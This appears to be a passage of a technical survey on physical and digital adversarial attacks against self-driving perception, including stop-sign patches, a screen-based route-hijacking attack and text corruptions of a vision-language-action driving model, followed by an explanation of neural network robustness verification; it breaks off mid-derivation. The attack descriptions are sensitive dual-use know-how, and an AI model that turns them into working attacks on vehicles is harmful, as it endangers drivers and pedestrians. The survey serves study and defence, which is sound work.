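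Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run the sign. They printed five altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the targeted detectors found them at each distance. They then removed detections to match those rates in a driving simulator that included the car's tracker, planner and controller. None of the five signs made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, even though the most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector.

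The measurements for that attack explain the gap:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

*Share of video frames in which the detector found the sign.*

Beyond 20 metres, this detector missed the unaltered sign as well as the altered one. Its misses of the altered sign there still count as successes for the attack, and they account for more than three quarters of the attack's 71.2% average success rate. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the car had time to stop, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

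Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to reflect how a car approaches a sign. Earlier designers had trained their patterns on signs of all sizes equally, but an approaching camera records far more frames in which the sign is small. At a constant speed, driving from 40 metres away to 20 takes as long as driving from 20 metres to the sign, but the sign's image only doubles in size over the first stretch. The redesign weights each size by how often it occurs and ignores distances at which the car is too close to stop or too far away to detect the sign.

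With both changes, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to an average of about 70%, ranging from 10% for one detector at 25 miles per hour to 100% for several combinations. These figures come from ten runs each, and the simulator dropped each frame's detection at random within a distance band, which again assumes that frames are independent.

In the same experiments, an attack's effect could depend on how hard the car braked. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs 36 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, and about 20 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. With Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with gentle braking and in none with hard braking. The redesigned version succeeded in every run at both braking rates.

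Older attacks were more effective at hiding pedestrians than stop signs. An existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide the wearer led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. Whether an older attack affects the car therefore depends on both the object it hides and how hard the car brakes.

### Commercial cars and remembered signs

Researchers can rarely inspect the software in a car on sale, so they test it by driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent models from among the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. The researchers rebuilt three published methods of hiding signs from detectors and computed the patterns using two publicly available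 detectors. They drove each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector three times.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign in every run. The other two fooled one car's stop-sign function in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detectors. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which methods would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one of the two that succeeded had a reported rate of 18.9%.

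The researchers suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly, long after an ordinary tracker would have dropped it. These cars store a sign with its location and clear it only after passing that point.

This makes hiding a sign harder than faking one. To hide a sign, the attacker has to prevent every detection that could put it into memory, but a fake sign needs to get in only once. Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign, and the attack works with probability x at each, independently:

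hiding succeeds with probability x^m

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and two chances, hiding works 25% of the time and faking works 75% of the time. With five chances, hiding drops to 3% and faking rises to 97%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to published attacks, using road speeds and success rates measured at different distances. The estimated success rate of one hiding attack with full knowledge of the detector fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. In another pair of attacks, from one earlier paper, the hiding attack's per-frame success rate was about three times the faking attack's. Once the calculation included memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

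Memory cannot fully explain the results on the four cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the one they fooled had it. The researchers call memory one possible major factor, since they could not look inside the systems.

The test conditions probably also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove on an empty rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour. If a sign is detectable from 30 metres and a car needs one second to store it, a car at that speed has about 13 chances to store it, but a car at 30 miles per hour has only about two. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in about 24% of slow approaches and 79% of fast ones. The commercial tests also covered only attacks that hide signs, not attacks that fake them, which a car's memory of signs makes easier.

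### Rules and controllers that overrule the network

Other parts of a driving system can reject a wrong output even when it lasts. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They placed patches in a simulated town without changing the programs' code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs.

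Steering attacks failed on TCP and NEAT. The patches changed the direction each network chose, but the car did not follow it. Both programs compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. A conventional controller then smooths the commands. When the researchers replaced the network's direction with a constant left turn, the car still stayed in its lane.

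TCP left its lane only after the researchers switched off its GPS rules. NEAT resisted the patch even then, probably because of its controller. In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, the GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense because a planned route shows where a car should go but not whether the road ahead is clear. A rule that overrode unexpected braking would sometimes drive the car into a real obstacle. A needless stop is often harmless, but on a fast road it can cause a rear-end collision.

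### Errors that build up over many cycles

Feedback normally corrects small steering errors. Suppose a wrong output makes a car travelling at 20 metres per second veer left at one degree per second. If the error lasts a single frame of 0.1 seconds, the car's heading is off by a tenth of a degree, the next frame shows the slight drift, and the controller steers back.

If the error persists, the sideways shift grows with the square of time, to 0.17 metres after one second, 0.7 after two and 1.6 after three. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after about 2.2 seconds. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made lane-centring systems steer out of the lane within a driver's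 reaction time.

JackZebra, the attack introduced in *Beyond Crash*, uses feedback against the car. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the vehicle. Before the attack, a computer prepares patches for five steering directions: 18 and 6 degrees to the left, straight ahead, and 6 and 18 degrees to the right. During the drive, a rear-facing camera estimates how far the victim has strayed from the attacker's chosen route, and in which direction it is heading. The software then calculates a correction:

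steering correction = −k₁ × sideways distance from the route − k₂ × error in direction

The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each correction, and the screen shows the patch closest to the result. A lane-keeping system uses the same kind of calculation, but here the attacker has chosen the route.

The researchers tested the attack in CARLA on 39 pairs of routes, each pairing the victim's intended route with a different one that the attacker wanted it to take. With each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, the victim reached the attacker's destination in 34 of the 39 pairs. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had to control more junctions. With SimLingo, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and 10 of 13 with three.

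The patches were less reliable than these results suggest, as only 73% of patch changes moved SimLingo's steering in the intended direction. When a patch failed, the attacker's camera could detect the remaining error and the software could show a stronger patch. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign without such feedback can fail because of a single bad frame.

TCP is also one of the programs on which Wong and colleagues' steering patches failed. The two studies used different versions of TCP and different attacks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. *Beyond Crash* used a moving patch that stayed in view and changed as needed, while Wong and colleagues fixed each patch in one place. Still, the comparison suggests that a rule that stops one steering attack may not stop another.

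In most tests of JackZebra, the attacker knew the victim model's weights, although patches also transferred to other versions of TCP on four routes. On a route tested in 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack did not succeed in three, including two where heavy rain blurred the patch. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful hijacks on 14 short routes from 13 to 9, but in the four additional failures the victim had already completed 98–99% of the attacker's route.

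The physical test was much simpler. A small indoor car, programmed to drive straight, followed another car with a phone screen on its back. Displaying a "left" patch on the screen changed the following car's average steering angle to 20.5 degrees left, and a "right" patch changed it to 13.1 degrees right. This shows that an image on a screen can steer a camera-guided vehicle outside a simulator, but the test did not demonstrate hijacking a route.

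### End-to-end driving in closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds altered inputs to a network and records its outputs without using them to control the vehicle. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran this kind of test on live data from a real vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so each error affects the next input. Researchers usually run closed-loop tests in simulators.

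Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked only the cameras of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, and left their other sensors alone. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause in a camera's image stabiliser, and another the coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light:

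| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| Strong stripes | all | 0.26 | 60 |
| Strong stripes | 1 in 4 | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong stripes | 1 in 11 | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur almost completely disabled both programs, even though their other sensors still worked. Blurring just one frame in 11, or about two a second at 20 frames a second, left Transfuser with a score of 36. A program that completed a route but had two collisions with other vehicles would get the same score. Occasional errors can therefore be dangerous if they occur at a bad moment.

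The results for stripes are erratic, and some attacked drives scored higher than Interfuser's normal drive. All the scores come from one simulated route of 1,130 metres, so the large drops under continuous blur are more informative than the exact order of the scores. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller with reducing the damage, but the controller also made the program so cautious that it ran out of time on the normal drive, after 74% of the route.

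In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) report that barely visible image changes substantially worsened driving in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker needs gradients from part of the target network or from a similar network, but not the weights of the part that plans the path. This kind of attack changes the digital image, so the attacker also needs a way to alter the camera's data.

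Attackers can also target the instructions given to vision-language-action models. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted only the text given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models by scrambling words, changing capital letters or adding typing errors. They chose each corruption at random during closed-loop drives, and up to 72% of the attacks on the car's path succeeded.

An attack counted as successful if the car's average distance from the correct path over several consecutive steps exceeded its distance with clean text by more than a set amount. This definition keeps a simulator's ordinary drift from counting as an attack, but it does not require a crash. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured collisions separately and found that they increased. Simple rules for filtering the text prevented much of the harm.

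### Do physical attacks matter in practice?

There is substantial evidence for doubting the importance of these attacks. Older stop-sign attacks seldom made the simulated car run the sign, most attacks on commercial cars failed, and GPS-based rules defeated steering patches. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test patches on models that plan a car's path. Averaged over all the drives, physical patches lowered one model's score by at most 3.3%, although digital changes to the image badly degraded the same model's performance. An attacker also has simpler options, such as covering a stop sign with a bag so that a car misses it.

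Most of these attacks failed because their designers ignored how the rest of the car would respond. When designers accounted for tracking and braking distance, the success rate in the main simulated stop-sign tests rose from zero to about 70%. JackZebra goes further by adjusting the attack during the drive. Remembering signs it has already detected protects a car against attacks that hide them, but it also gives attackers a reason to use fake signs instead.

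Adapting an attack adds requirements. The redesigned stop-sign attack relied on knowing the detector, and JackZebra needs a second vehicle that stays in front of the victim. The commercial tests did not include the redesigned attack, because Wang, Xie and colleagues chose only methods that had already worked in the physical world on detectors other than the one used to design them. These tests therefore cannot show whether it would have done better than 6.67%.

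The two sides are partly answering different questions. The low overall success rate is reassuring for a driver who happens to pass a sign with an old research pattern on it. But a determined attacker will look for one weak function in one popular model, and could buy or rent the same car to practise on. One of the four cars had such a weakness, which the researchers reported to its manufacturer. The average over 30 combinations is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a targeted attack, but the two successes are weak evidence of how many other models are vulnerable.

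These experiments include no recorded harm to members of the public. Most took place in simulators, and the physical ones used small cars or an empty car park. The attack on the commercial car kept a stop sign off its display while a researcher drove past the sign at 5 miles per hour. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible, but estimating how often attacks injure people would require crash and incident records. Even those records could miss some attacks, because a projected image disappears when the attacker switches it off, and an investigator may see only an ordinary failure to detect an obstacle.

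## The property that local robustness verification proves

A proof of local robustness covers every input in a specified set, including those no attacker has tried. Its usefulness depends on how well the engineer chose that set and the output required for inputs in it.

### Labels, tolerances and margins

Take an input x0 whose correct class is c, and let B be the box of inputs in which each value differs from x0 by at most epsilon. A classifier f, which computes a score for each class, is locally robust at x0 if the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the box:

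f_c(x) > f_i(x) for every x in B and every other class i

A network that outputs a quantity, such as an acceleration, has no label to preserve. Its output has to stay within a tolerance T of a reference value r:

|f(x) − r| < T for every x in B

The reference can be the true value, if someone knows it, or the network's own output at x0.

A margin puts both conditions into the same form. For a classifier, the margin m(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. If "pedestrian" scores 4.1 and the runner-up 3.2, the margin is 0.9. For a quantity, m(x) = T − |f(x) − r|. If the reference acceleration is −2.0 metres per second squared and the tolerance is 0.5, an output of −1.7 has a margin of 0.2 and an output of −1.4 has a margin of −0.1. In both cases, local robustness means that

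the smallest value of m(x) in B is above 0

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extends the network with a final layer that subtracts each class's score from the original label's score. A verifier then only has to check the signs of the new outputs.

### The robustness radius of the braking network

The example network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4, and the car brakes when y is above 0. If "brake" is the correct answer at (1, 1), the margin is y itself. As long as epsilon is at most 1, neither reading can become negative, and the formula reduces to

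y = x2 + (the smaller of x1 and x2) − 0.4

The worst an attacker can do is to lower x2 to 1 − epsilon and keep x1 at least as large:

smallest y = 2(1 − epsilon) − 0.4 = 1.6 − 2·epsilon

This is positive when epsilon is below 0.8, so the robustness radius at (1, 1) is 0.8. When epsilon is exactly 0.8, x2 can fall to 0.2, where y is 0 and the car does not brake.

### Proved, counterexample or unknown

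A verifier takes a network, an input and an epsilon, and returns one of three answers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes them as 1 if the verifier proves local robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample and 0 if the result is inconclusive. A timeout is also inconclusive.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The rules of the annual competition for verifiers reflect this difference (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample that works when the organisers run it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

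A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. More realistically, a fast verifier might establish only that the braking network's output is at least 1.6 − 4·epsilon. This bound is correct but too low, so it proves robustness only for epsilon below 0.4. For epsilon between 0.4 and 0.8, the verifier has to answer "unknown" although the network is robust.

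Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of their Reluplex method are sound and complete, leaving aside rounding errors in the implementation. In the worst case, the method considers every combination of ReLUs being on or off, and each combination leaves a linear problem that standard algorithms can always solve. The number of combinations doubles with every added ReLU, and Meng and colleagues report that newer tools are commonly incomplete so that they can handle larger networks. These tools remain sound because a missed violation is worse than a false alarm.

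### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose an attacker may change the braking network's readings by up to 0.9 but tries changing only x1. The output never falls below 0.7, so the attack fails, even though the box contains (1, 0.1), which stops the car from braking. Random testing can also miss failures. With epsilon = 0.81, the points where the car does not brake fill about 0.6% of the box, so a test of 100 random points would miss them all more than half the time.

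Gradient-based attacks search far better than this, but researchers can train networks to defeat them. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and trained the networks to be correct and robust on most other inputs, so that attacks would not easily find the planted ones. The 2026 competition included 60 cases built on the same idea. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD before attempting a proof, found no counterexamples, while two more sophisticated tools found them in 39 and 45 cases. These networks are artificial, and nobody knows how often ordinary training produces counterexamples that are this hard to find.

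Another competitor, SobolBox, samples outputs, looks for the extremes and reports the property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers accepted 559 of the tool's answers and penalised 2. However, they generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they may accept a false claim of proof if no other tool refutes it.

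Attacks and proofs together can still locate the robustness radius. Every counterexample gives an upper bound, because the radius cannot exceed the counterexample's distance from x0. Every proof gives a lower bound, because a box contains all the smaller boxes around the same point. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats the search for the radius as a series of such questions. With a complete verifier and the braking network, halving the interval each time would go like this:

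| Epsilon tried | Smallest y | Answer | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | proved | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | proved | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | −0.15 | counterexample | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | −0.025 | counterexample | 0.75 and 0.8125 |

An incomplete verifier usually underestimates the radius, as *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) points out. The pessimistic bound above would certify a radius of only 0.4. A low certified radius can therefore come from a fragile network or a weak verifier, and only a counterexample can distinguish the two cases.

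Katz and colleagues bounded radii in this way at five arbitrary inputs to one of their aircraft networks. At one input, they found a counterexample for an epsilon of 0.05 and proved robustness for 0.025, so the radius lies between the two. At three others, they proved robustness for 0.1, the largest value they tried, so those radii have no known upper bound.

### Comparing every pair of inputs

Local robustness concerns inputs near a given input, whereas global robustness compares all pairs of nearby inputs in a region. Requiring every such pair to have the same label would rule out any network that gives different labels in a connected region, because inputs on either side of the boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. Katz and colleagues therefore require that the scores of any two inputs within epsilon of each other differ by less than a tolerance. *Differential Zonotopes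 for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) instead allows label changes when the network's confidence is low.

The braking network has a global property that if any two inputs differ by at most epsilon in each reading, their outputs differ by at most 2·epsilon. So wherever the output y is positive, the car keeps braking if each reading changes by less than y/2. This limit is 0.8 at (1, 1) and 0.35 at (0.1, 1), and neither input needs a separate proof.

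Such a proof is harder for a realistic network. The verifier must reason about two copies of the network at once, over a large region where few ReLUs stay on or off throughout. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness for only a few dozen. *Differential Zonotopes* reports verifying networks ten times as large as earlier methods could, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also addresses properties that relate several runs of one network. The standard format for verification problems could not express such properties until its 2026 version.

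### The ACAS Xu rules

A third kind of property states what the output should be throughout a region, with no reference input. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a general form in which the output must satisfy condition Ψ whenever the input satisfies condition Φ. Local robustness is the special case in which Φ means "inside the box around x0" and Ψ means "class c has the highest score". An engineer who understands the inputs can choose a more useful Φ than this box.

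The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the standard example. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table need less than 3 megabytes. Each has six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

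Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks:

| Rule | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | As in rule 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 |
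| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated |
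| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network from rule 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |

Some verifiers can now check all ten rules. The 2026 competition applied rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 cases in total. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled every case within a limit of 116 seconds, proving that the rule held in 139 cases and finding violations in 47.

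Verifying a rule like these can show that the network's advice is correct. A locally robust network can still violate such a rule, because robustness requires only that the advice stay the same. A network can also satisfy a rule without being locally robust. Rule 3, for example, allows the advice to switch between "strong left" and "strong right" from one point to the next.

The rules also depend on the judgement of the people who write them, so a counterexample is not always a fault in the network. The counterexamples to rule 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The counterexample to rule 8 was a real discrepancy from the original table, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining.

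Proving that a network follows a rule may reveal little about whether it prevents collisions. Rule 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. At the same height they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees a second. The proof shows that the network does not classify this situation as clear, but it does not show that the network's advice would prevent a crash.

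### When the original output is already wrong

Some definitions, such as the one in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), require every input in the box to receive the label that the network gives x0, even if that label is wrong. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout the box meets this requirement. It would fail if the definition used the correct class, because its margin at x0 is already negative.

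This is why certified accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and proved robust. One network in the 2026 competition correctly classified 83.54% of a set of small colour photographs, but its certified accuracy was 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

When a network estimates a quantity, the error in its original estimate can add to the deviation that a robustness proof allows. Suppose the network estimates a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 43, and a proof keeps its output within 2 metres of that estimate. The proof still allows an output of 38 metres, which is 5 metres too low. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how far a remaining-lifetime estimate is from the target value, which requires knowing that value.

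### When the output ought to change

As an intruder approaches, there must be some distance at which the correct advice changes from "clear of conflict" to a turn. Just outside that distance, even a perfect network has a robustness radius close to zero. A counterexample there may be an input in which the intruder is slightly closer and the network correctly advises a turn.

Huang and colleagues assume that every point in the chosen region has the same true class. The user has to justify that assumption, since the verifier cannot check it. Meng and colleagues warn that a perturbation set that is too large includes inputs whose correct label is different, and one that is too small makes the result uninformative.

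Katz and colleagues required a constant label in their test of the aircraft network, but they also propose limiting the change in each score instead. This suits inputs near a boundary, where a small change in the scores can legitimately change the label. It works less well when a small change in score causes a large change in action. In the braking network, a fall in y from 0.01 to −0.01 would be within a tolerance of 0.03 but would still release the brake.

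### When the input was never in the test set

A car's next camera frame will almost never lie inside a box around a test image. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by just one pixel changes some pixels along its edges by nearly the full brightness range, far more than a typical epsilon. Proofs for 10,000 test images prove nothing about a frame outside those boxes, though they are evidence about similar frames if the test images are representative.

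*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers usually care about all the relevant boxes, and speeds up verification by checking groups of similar boxes together. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with a program that generates them at random, and derives a statistical guarantee for the whole population. The guarantee covers inputs outside the test set, but it allows rare failures and depends on the program generating realistic inputs.

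*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* proposes checking each input while the network is in use. This removes the gap between the inputs tested and those encountered in operation, provided the verifier finishes before the controller has to act. Because new inputs are unlabelled, the check can establish only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

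## How reachable output sets are computed

The box around an input contains infinitely many points, so no verifier can run the network on each of them. Reachability analysis instead starts from a description of the whole box and computes how each layer transforms it, ending with a set that contains every output the network can give for inputs in the box. The verifier then checks whether this reachable set touches a forbidden region. For the braking network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4, the forbidden region is y ≤ 0, where the car fails to brake.

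The exact reachable set is often too complicated to compute, so many methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the exact one. If the over-approximation does not overlap the forbidden region, the property holds. If it does, the verifier has to return "unknown", because the network may never produce any of the values in the overlap.

Linear layers are easy to handle because a weighted sum only stretches, rotates, flattens or shifts a set. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLU neurons, which bend the set because their inputs can have either sign within it. Stable neurons, which stay on or off throughout the set, act as linear functions.

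With epsilon = 0.5 around (1, 1), both readings of the braking network lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The sum neuron is stable because its input lies between 1 and 3, while the difference neuron is unstable because its input lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of y is 1.6 − 2·epsilon = 0.6, and the methods below differ in how close they come to it.

### Intervals

The simplest method stores a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, then a layer with weights W and biases b gives

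new midpoints = Wc + b

new half-widths = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The ReLU then replaces each lower bound l with max(0, l) and each upper bound u with max(0, u). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, traces this kind of analysis for ReLU networks to 2018, when researchers enclosed a network's outputs in a box.

In the braking network, the sum neuron outputs between 1 and 3, and the difference neuron outputs between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is in the forbidden region, so these interval bounds do not prove that the car brakes.

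The two extremes in that calculation cannot occur together. The sum is 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), where the difference is 0, and the difference is 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), where the sum is 2. Intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same two readings, so they lose precision wherever neurons share inputs, which happens at every layer after the first in an ordinary network.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps a record of what the neurons have in common. It consists of a centre c and direction vectors v1 to vm:

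x = c + e1·v1 + … + em·vm, with every e between −1 and 1

The numbers e1 to em are the coefficients of the direction vectors. Each one represents a source of uncertainty, and neurons affected by the same source share it. A linear layer changes the centre c to Wc + b and each direction v to Wv, with no loss of precision. To find a neuron's range, the verifier sums the absolute values of the neuron's entries in the direction vectors, then adds the total to the neuron's centre value for the upper bound and subtracts it for the lower bound.

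For the braking network, x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 1 + 0.5·e2, so

sum = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

difference = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2

The graph of an unstable ReLU has a corner, which a zonotope cannot reproduce. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclosed the graph in a parallelogram in their 2018 method, DeepZ. If the neuron's input lies between l and u, then

output = λ·input + μ + μ·e_new

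λ = u / (u − l)

μ = −u·l / (2(u − l))

The new weight e_new covers the error, so every unstable neuron adds one direction to the zonotope. Singh and colleagues proved that this slope λ minimizes the parallelogram's area.

For the difference neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Its output becomes 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3, and the network's output is

y = 1.35 + 0.25·e1 + 0.75·e2 − 0.25·e3

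The lowest value is 1.35 − 1.25 = 0.1. This is above 0, so the zonotope proves that the car brakes. It succeeds where intervals fail because a change in e1 raises or lowers both neurons together, and half of its effect on y cancels.

The zonotope also contains impossible values. The difference neuron's output now ranges from −0.5 to 1 (0.25 ± 0.75), although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. The value −0.5 occurs at the input (0.5, 1.5), where the parallelogram extends below the ReLU's graph.

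In their 2018 tests, Singh and colleagues verified 97% of the properties at epsilon = 0.1 for a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons that had been trained to resist attack, taking an average of 133 seconds. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share verified fell from 97% at epsilon = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 seconds to 17, because larger boxes make more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a direction.

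### The triangle and the approximate star

The smallest convex shape (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

output ≥ 0

output ≥ input

output ≤ u(input − l) / (u − l)

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this triangle relaxation to Ehlers. The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, half that of the DeepZ parallelogram. The two shapes share an upper edge, but the triangle has no region below 0.

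A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, because each of its weights ranges from −1 to 1 regardless of the others. A star set removes this restriction:

x = c + a1·v1 + … + am·vm, with Pa ≤ q

The matrix P and the vector q define any number of linear inequalities on a star's weights, a1 to am. A zonotope is the special case in which the only inequalities are −1 ≤ ai ≤ 1 for each weight. A linear layer changes the centre and directions of a star, as it does for a zonotope, and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

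Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced star methods for neural networks in 2019. Their approximate version gives each unstable neuron a new weight for its output and adds the triangle's three inequalities. In the braking network, the new weight a3 is the difference neuron's output, and the inequalities are

a3 ≥ 0

a3 ≥ 0.5·a1 − 0.5·a2

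a3 ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·a1 − 0.25·a2

The network's output is y = 1.6 + 0.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 − a3. Finding its smallest value is a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Fast standard algorithms exist for this. The minimum is 0.1, at a1 = a2 = −1 and a3 = 0.5. These values of a1 and a2 correspond to the input (0.5, 0.5), where the real neuron outputs 0 and the real y is 0.6. The triangle allows the neuron's output to be 0.5 there because it is tallest where the neuron's input is 0.

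The star is smaller than the zonotope but gives the same bound on y. The network subtracts the difference neuron's output, so a low y requires a high value of that neuron, and the two shapes have the same upper edge. The lower edge matters when a later layer adds the neuron's output. Suppose another neuron computes ReLU(a3 + 0.2). With the zonotope, its input appears to range from −0.3 to 1.2, so the verifier treats it as unstable and adds a second approximation. With the star, its input is at least 0.2, so the neuron is stable and adds no further error.

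The triangle's height at input 0, −u·l/(u − l), roughly indicates how much precision is lost at a neuron. It is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, but only 0.095 for a range of the same width from −0.1 to 1.9. The methods therefore lose the most precision at neurons with wide ranges centred near 0. Errors also compound, because a loose bound in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which makes more neurons unstable and their triangles taller.

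### Following the output back to the inputs

Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a version called CROWN. It bounds each neuron's activation function with one straight line above and another below, then substitutes these lines for the neurons until the output has a bound that depends only on the inputs.

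The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line to use. For a lower bound on the output, a positive coefficient requires the lower line and a negative one the upper line. In the braking network, the difference neuron has a coefficient of −1, so CROWN uses its upper line, 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.5 − 0.4

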